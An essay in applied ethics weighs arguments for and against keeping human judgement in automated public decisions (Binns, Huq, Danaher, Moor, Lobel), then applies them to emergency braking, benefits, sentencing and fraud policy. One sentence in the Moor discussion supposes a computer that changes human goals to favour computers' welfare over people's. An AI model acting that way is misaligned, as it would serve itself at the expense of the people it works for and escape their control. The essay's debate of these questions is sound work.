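Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. For example, software trained on old claims treats a woman who missed three appointments as similar to others who did, whereas a caseworker can ask her what happened.

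Caseworkers also generalise, often without noticing. Binns recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency, and that some people may get more individual justice than others. If two claimants have the same facts but a caseworker reconsiders only one of their cases, human judgement has made the system less equal.

### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

The most detailed objection to the dignity argument comes from the American legal scholar Aziz Huq. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but does not think it justifies a general right, for several reasons:

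- An interview with a hurried official can be humiliating. A powerful stranger examines the claimant's failings and may simply dislike her, so an impersonal machine may respect her dignity more.
- The law often fixes which facts count. If a benefit depends only on income and the number of children, nothing else the claimant says can change the answer.
- Reviewers make new mistakes, and the people who appeal may be the richest or best educated instead of those the machine wronged.
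- If software ignores a relevant fact, it is better to correct the software for everyone than to let individuals ask for exceptions.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. This is probably better for common problems. If illness often explains missed appointments, the agency should make its software account for illness. But this takes time, and it does not help a claimant whose circumstances nobody foresaw.

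Huq's own proposal also excludes machines from decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, such as whether to waive a debt because of hardship or how severely to punish someone. His arguments therefore defeat a general right to a human decision but are compatible with a narrower one.

He also considers the objection that machines judge people by statistics about others. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past thinks so because it looks blue. If both are wrong, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation. In the same way, a statistic about people who miss appointments is a different kind of evidence of fraud from a bank statement that shows undeclared wages.

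Huq accepts that this difference can matter when the state assigns responsibility for past conduct, particularly when it wants to deter others. But software can also use evidence about an individual, such as a bank statement, and a caseworker can also rely on statistics. The objection is therefore a good reason to require evidence about the individual before accusing her of fraud, whether a person or software makes the decision.

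A claimant who wants to challenge a decision also needs evidence of her own. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations are insufficient for this. It proposes letting people see the data the system used about them, test a limited number of alternative inputs and supply further information. It also proposes telling them about predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally good models give different answers. If three equally accurate models would have approved Taylor's application and one refused it, she would have a strong reason to object. None of this requires a person to make the first decision, but somebody has to consider the objection.

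### Legitimacy and the choice of goals

1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Algorithmic systems limit people's participation and understanding.
3. Therefore, relying on them threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher develops this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He modelled it on David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Estlund holds that being right about what a government should do does not give an expert authority over everyone else. If this is also true of machines, greater accuracy does not make them legitimate. Koulu contrasts Danaher's position with instrumental arguments for human control, such as the need for someone to be legally liable.

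*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This seems right for many systems. Hardly anyone understands the program that times a city's traffic lights, but this wrongs nobody. A program that stops a family's income without letting them find out why is different. Huq also points out that defendants can find a court as baffling as an algorithm, and that governments make many decisions without giving reasons.

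Danaher's first premise is more convincing when applied to the whole system than to each decision. Most citizens could not explain how a court reached a particular judgment, but their representatives can question the rules and change them. If no official understood how the benefits software treated claimants, parliament would lose that ability.

Legitimacy is also different from popularity. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia studied whether the public would find robot judges fair, partly because people are more likely to obey laws that seem fair. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq in The Regulatory Review, suggests that people may eventually call for decisions by AI. If they did, public confidence would be a weaker reason to keep human judges, but Danaher's argument would be unaffected.

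Moor thought computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or their order of priority. People judge every other decision by these goals and have no further standard for judging the goals themselves. A computer that could change them might promote the welfare of computers at people's expense and still be succeeding by its own standards.

*Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a later paper, objects that people cannot reserve value judgments for themselves in this way, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. For example, software that flags claims with a score above 80 already reflects a judgment about how many honest people the agency may suspect to catch one fraudster.

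This is a serious problem for a strict separation between human goals and machine decisions. People can still identify the most important value judgements in a system, set them deliberately and revise them. In *AllotNet*, a person sets the weights the model uses and can read them directly. This is harder with a language model, whose developers cannot list all the value judgements it has absorbed.

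Lehle and Kaesmayr reach a similar conclusion about one kind of expert work, qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort passages of text into categories. They hold that an AI system may suggest categories but people must accept or reject them, because a category's adequacy depends on whether researchers can defend their interpretation. In their view, this remains true however capable the AI becomes. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested whether the arrangement improves anyone's work. A critic could also reply that researchers could agree to change what counts as adequate.

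### Keeping skills and the power to change course

1. People must be able to take over when a machine fails, and to change what it does.
2. People who never do a task lose the ability to do it or to judge how well a machine does it.
3. Therefore, people must continue to do some of the task.

This argument applies even if the system is more accurate than people, because the system may still break down or need replacing. The evidence that people lose skills without practice is mixed, but the second premise is more plausible for new staff, who might never acquire the skills. The argument supports only as much practice as staff need to maintain their skills. If caseworkers handled 500 of the agency's 10,000 claims and made mistakes in 6% of them, compared with 2% for the software, the practice would lead to about 20 additional mistakes.

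One objection is that those 20 claimants should not be made worse off so that caseworkers can practise. Caseworkers could practise on old claims instead, as pilots do in simulators. This would maintain much of their skill, but they would not learn from old claims that a new kind of job has made incomes harder to assess. An agency could have caseworkers decide a few current claims in parallel with the software, and a senior colleague could decide any claim where the two results differed.

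To remain able to change how a task is done, an agency needs suitable contracts and staff who understand the whole system, as well as skilled caseworkers. Even an agency with excellent caseworkers may depend on one provider because it has no copy of its own records or no right to change the software.

### Lobel's case for keeping people out

The law professor Orly Lobel reaches the opposite conclusion. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most strongly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, even when there is good evidence that automation works. She argues that the law should sometimes give people a right to an AI decision, require organisations to automate, and even prohibit human intervention:

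1. The law should favour whatever best achieves goals that people have agreed on.
2. AI sometimes achieves those goals better than people do, and human intervention makes the results worse.
3. Therefore, the law should sometimes require automation and keep people out of the loop.

Lobel wants lawmakers to compare people and machines on current performance, access, opacity, how easily someone can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. In 2023, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a human safety driver in self-driving trucks. Lobel approves of the veto because she thinks a human override could make the trucks less safe. She wants the law to address drivers' job losses separately, for instance through retraining and social welfare.

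Lobel's aviation example is less convincing. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She describes this as keeping humans out of the loop, but the pilots are still in the cockpit and can disconnect the autopilot. She also cites an official figure that human error causes 94% of serious road crashes. The figure does not show how many crashes automation would prevent, because automated vehicles can fail in ways that human drivers do not.

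Nobody's dignity suffers if software grants a right without an interview. For example, many Americans who qualify to have their criminal records cleared must first apply, and Lobel endorses the legal scholar Colleen Chien's proposal that the state clear them automatically. A benefits agency could similarly pay people who are entitled to money but have never claimed it.

Langford (2020) also wants critics to weigh machine failures against human ones. This demand is sensible and exposes a double standard in many arguments about AI. But Lobel's first premise depends on people having already agreed on the goals. When they disagree, as they do about how harshly to punish crime, better performance cannot settle the dispute.

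### What people want to delegate

For *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), Lubars and Tan asked Americans on an online work platform about 100 tasks. Each person considered one task and chose from four levels: a person does it alone (1), a person leads and AI assists (2), AI leads and a person assists (3), or AI does it alone (4). No task averaged 3.5 or more, which they would have counted as an overall preference for full automation.

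| Task | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Scheduling an important business meeting | 3.0 |
| Diagnosing flu | 2.4 |
| Diagnosing cancer | 2.0 |
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 1.8 |
| Reading bedtime stories to one's child | 1.8 |
| Serving on a jury | 1.4 |
| Explaining a cancer diagnosis and the treatment options | 1.4 |

Willingness to delegate correlated most closely with trust in the machine's ability (0.52 when people considered doing the task themselves, 0.59 when they considered asking someone else). It had no significant correlation with the perceived impact of a failure after correction for multiple comparisons. This suggests that much of the reluctance was about capability and might fade as machines improve. That explanation fits bedtime stories less well. People rated the machine's ability only a little lower for these than for scheduling the meeting (3.2 against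 3.6 out of 5), but they found reading to their children far more rewarding and wanted to keep the leading role.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates capable chatbots. It also had only four or five answers per task in each version, and people often disagreed. Preferences are also hard to interpret. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human decide, which she considers irrational. She may be right, but some of those patients may have wanted something from a doctor besides the most accurate decision.

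### Four cases

The table applies the six arguments to four decisions, assuming that a machine is more accurate than any person wherever there is a correct answer.

| Argument | Emergency braking | Refusing a benefit | Sentencing | Setting fraud policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Fails | Fails where the law fixes the answer | Fails for predicting reoffending | Fails for forecasting results |
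| Stakes | Favours the machine | Favours the machine, with a delay before payments stop | Favours the machine for predictions | Favours a small trial first |
| Responsibility | The manufacturer must answer | An official must answer, but need not decide first | A person must answer for the punishment | The minister must answer for the policy |
| Dignity | Does not apply | Survives for hardship and disputes | Survives | Hardly applies |
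| Legitimacy | Survives for safety rules | Survives for the rules and appeals | Survives for the rules and the power to punish | Survives |
| Skills | Very weak | Supports some practice | Supports some practice | Survives |

**Emergency braking.** A driver at 50 kilometres an hour who takes a second and a half to react travels about 21 metres before she brakes. A computer can react much sooner. In 1979 Moor imagined cars that were safer if people could not override them, and he thought there would be a persuasive moral argument for not letting them. None of the six arguments gives a good reason to require the driver's approval before the car brakes. People still have to decide how many unnecessary stops are acceptable for each collision prevented, but they can do this when they write the safety rules.

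**Refusing a benefit.** Hearings can be worthwhile even when the software is more accurate than the caseworker, because wrongly refusing someone a benefit can do more harm than wrongly paying someone. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 10 of them wrongly. A hundred claimants ask for a hearing, including 8 of the 10 who were wrongly refused. A caseworker corrects 6 of those mistakes but also reverses 9 correct refusals, so total errors rise from 10 to 13. If every error counts equally, Huq is right that the hearings made things worse. But if a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, the total harm falls from 100 units to 49.

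The dignity argument adds a reason that does not depend on this calculation. If the law lets the agency waive a debt for hardship, there may be no correct answer for the software to find, and the claimant has a good case for being able to explain her situation to someone who can act on it. Software could still decide whether her income is above a fixed limit. Together, the arguments that still apply give more support to a hearing on request, with payments continuing in the meantime, than to a five-minute human review of every refusal.

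**Sentencing.** Even a perfect prediction that a defendant has a 70% chance of reoffending does not determine whether that risk justifies another year in prison. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score must not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Daly's *Artificial Administration in Action* describes the ruling as an attempt to fit the "bureaucratic rationality" of such tools to the moral judgement that sentencing requires.

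Leaving that judgement to people can make sentencing inconsistent. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges increased sharply. Huq cites a study in which a defendant could get six more months in prison merely because his case went to a harsh judge. A machine could apply one moral view far more consistently. Someone who thinks punishment exists only to reduce crime would have little reason to refuse a machine judge, but anyone who sees it as a way for a community to hold one of its members to account has a reason to want a human judge, even if that means some inconsistency.

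**Setting fraud policy.** Suppose 200 of an agency's 10,000 claims are fraudulent. Its software forecasts that investigating the 500 most suspicious claims would find 120 frauds and disturb 380 honest claimants. Investigating 2,000 would find 180 frauds and disturb 1,820 honest claimants. Finding each of the 60 additional frauds would mean investigating, on average, 24 more honest people. Whether that is justified is a value judgment that can't be settled by the forecast, even if it is exactly right.

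This is a choice about priorities, which Moor would leave to people and Danaher would open to public participation. A minister who signs whatever policy the software recommends leaves that choice to the software. She needs advisers who understand the forecast well enough to question it, and some of them should know from their own work how an investigation affects an honest claimant.
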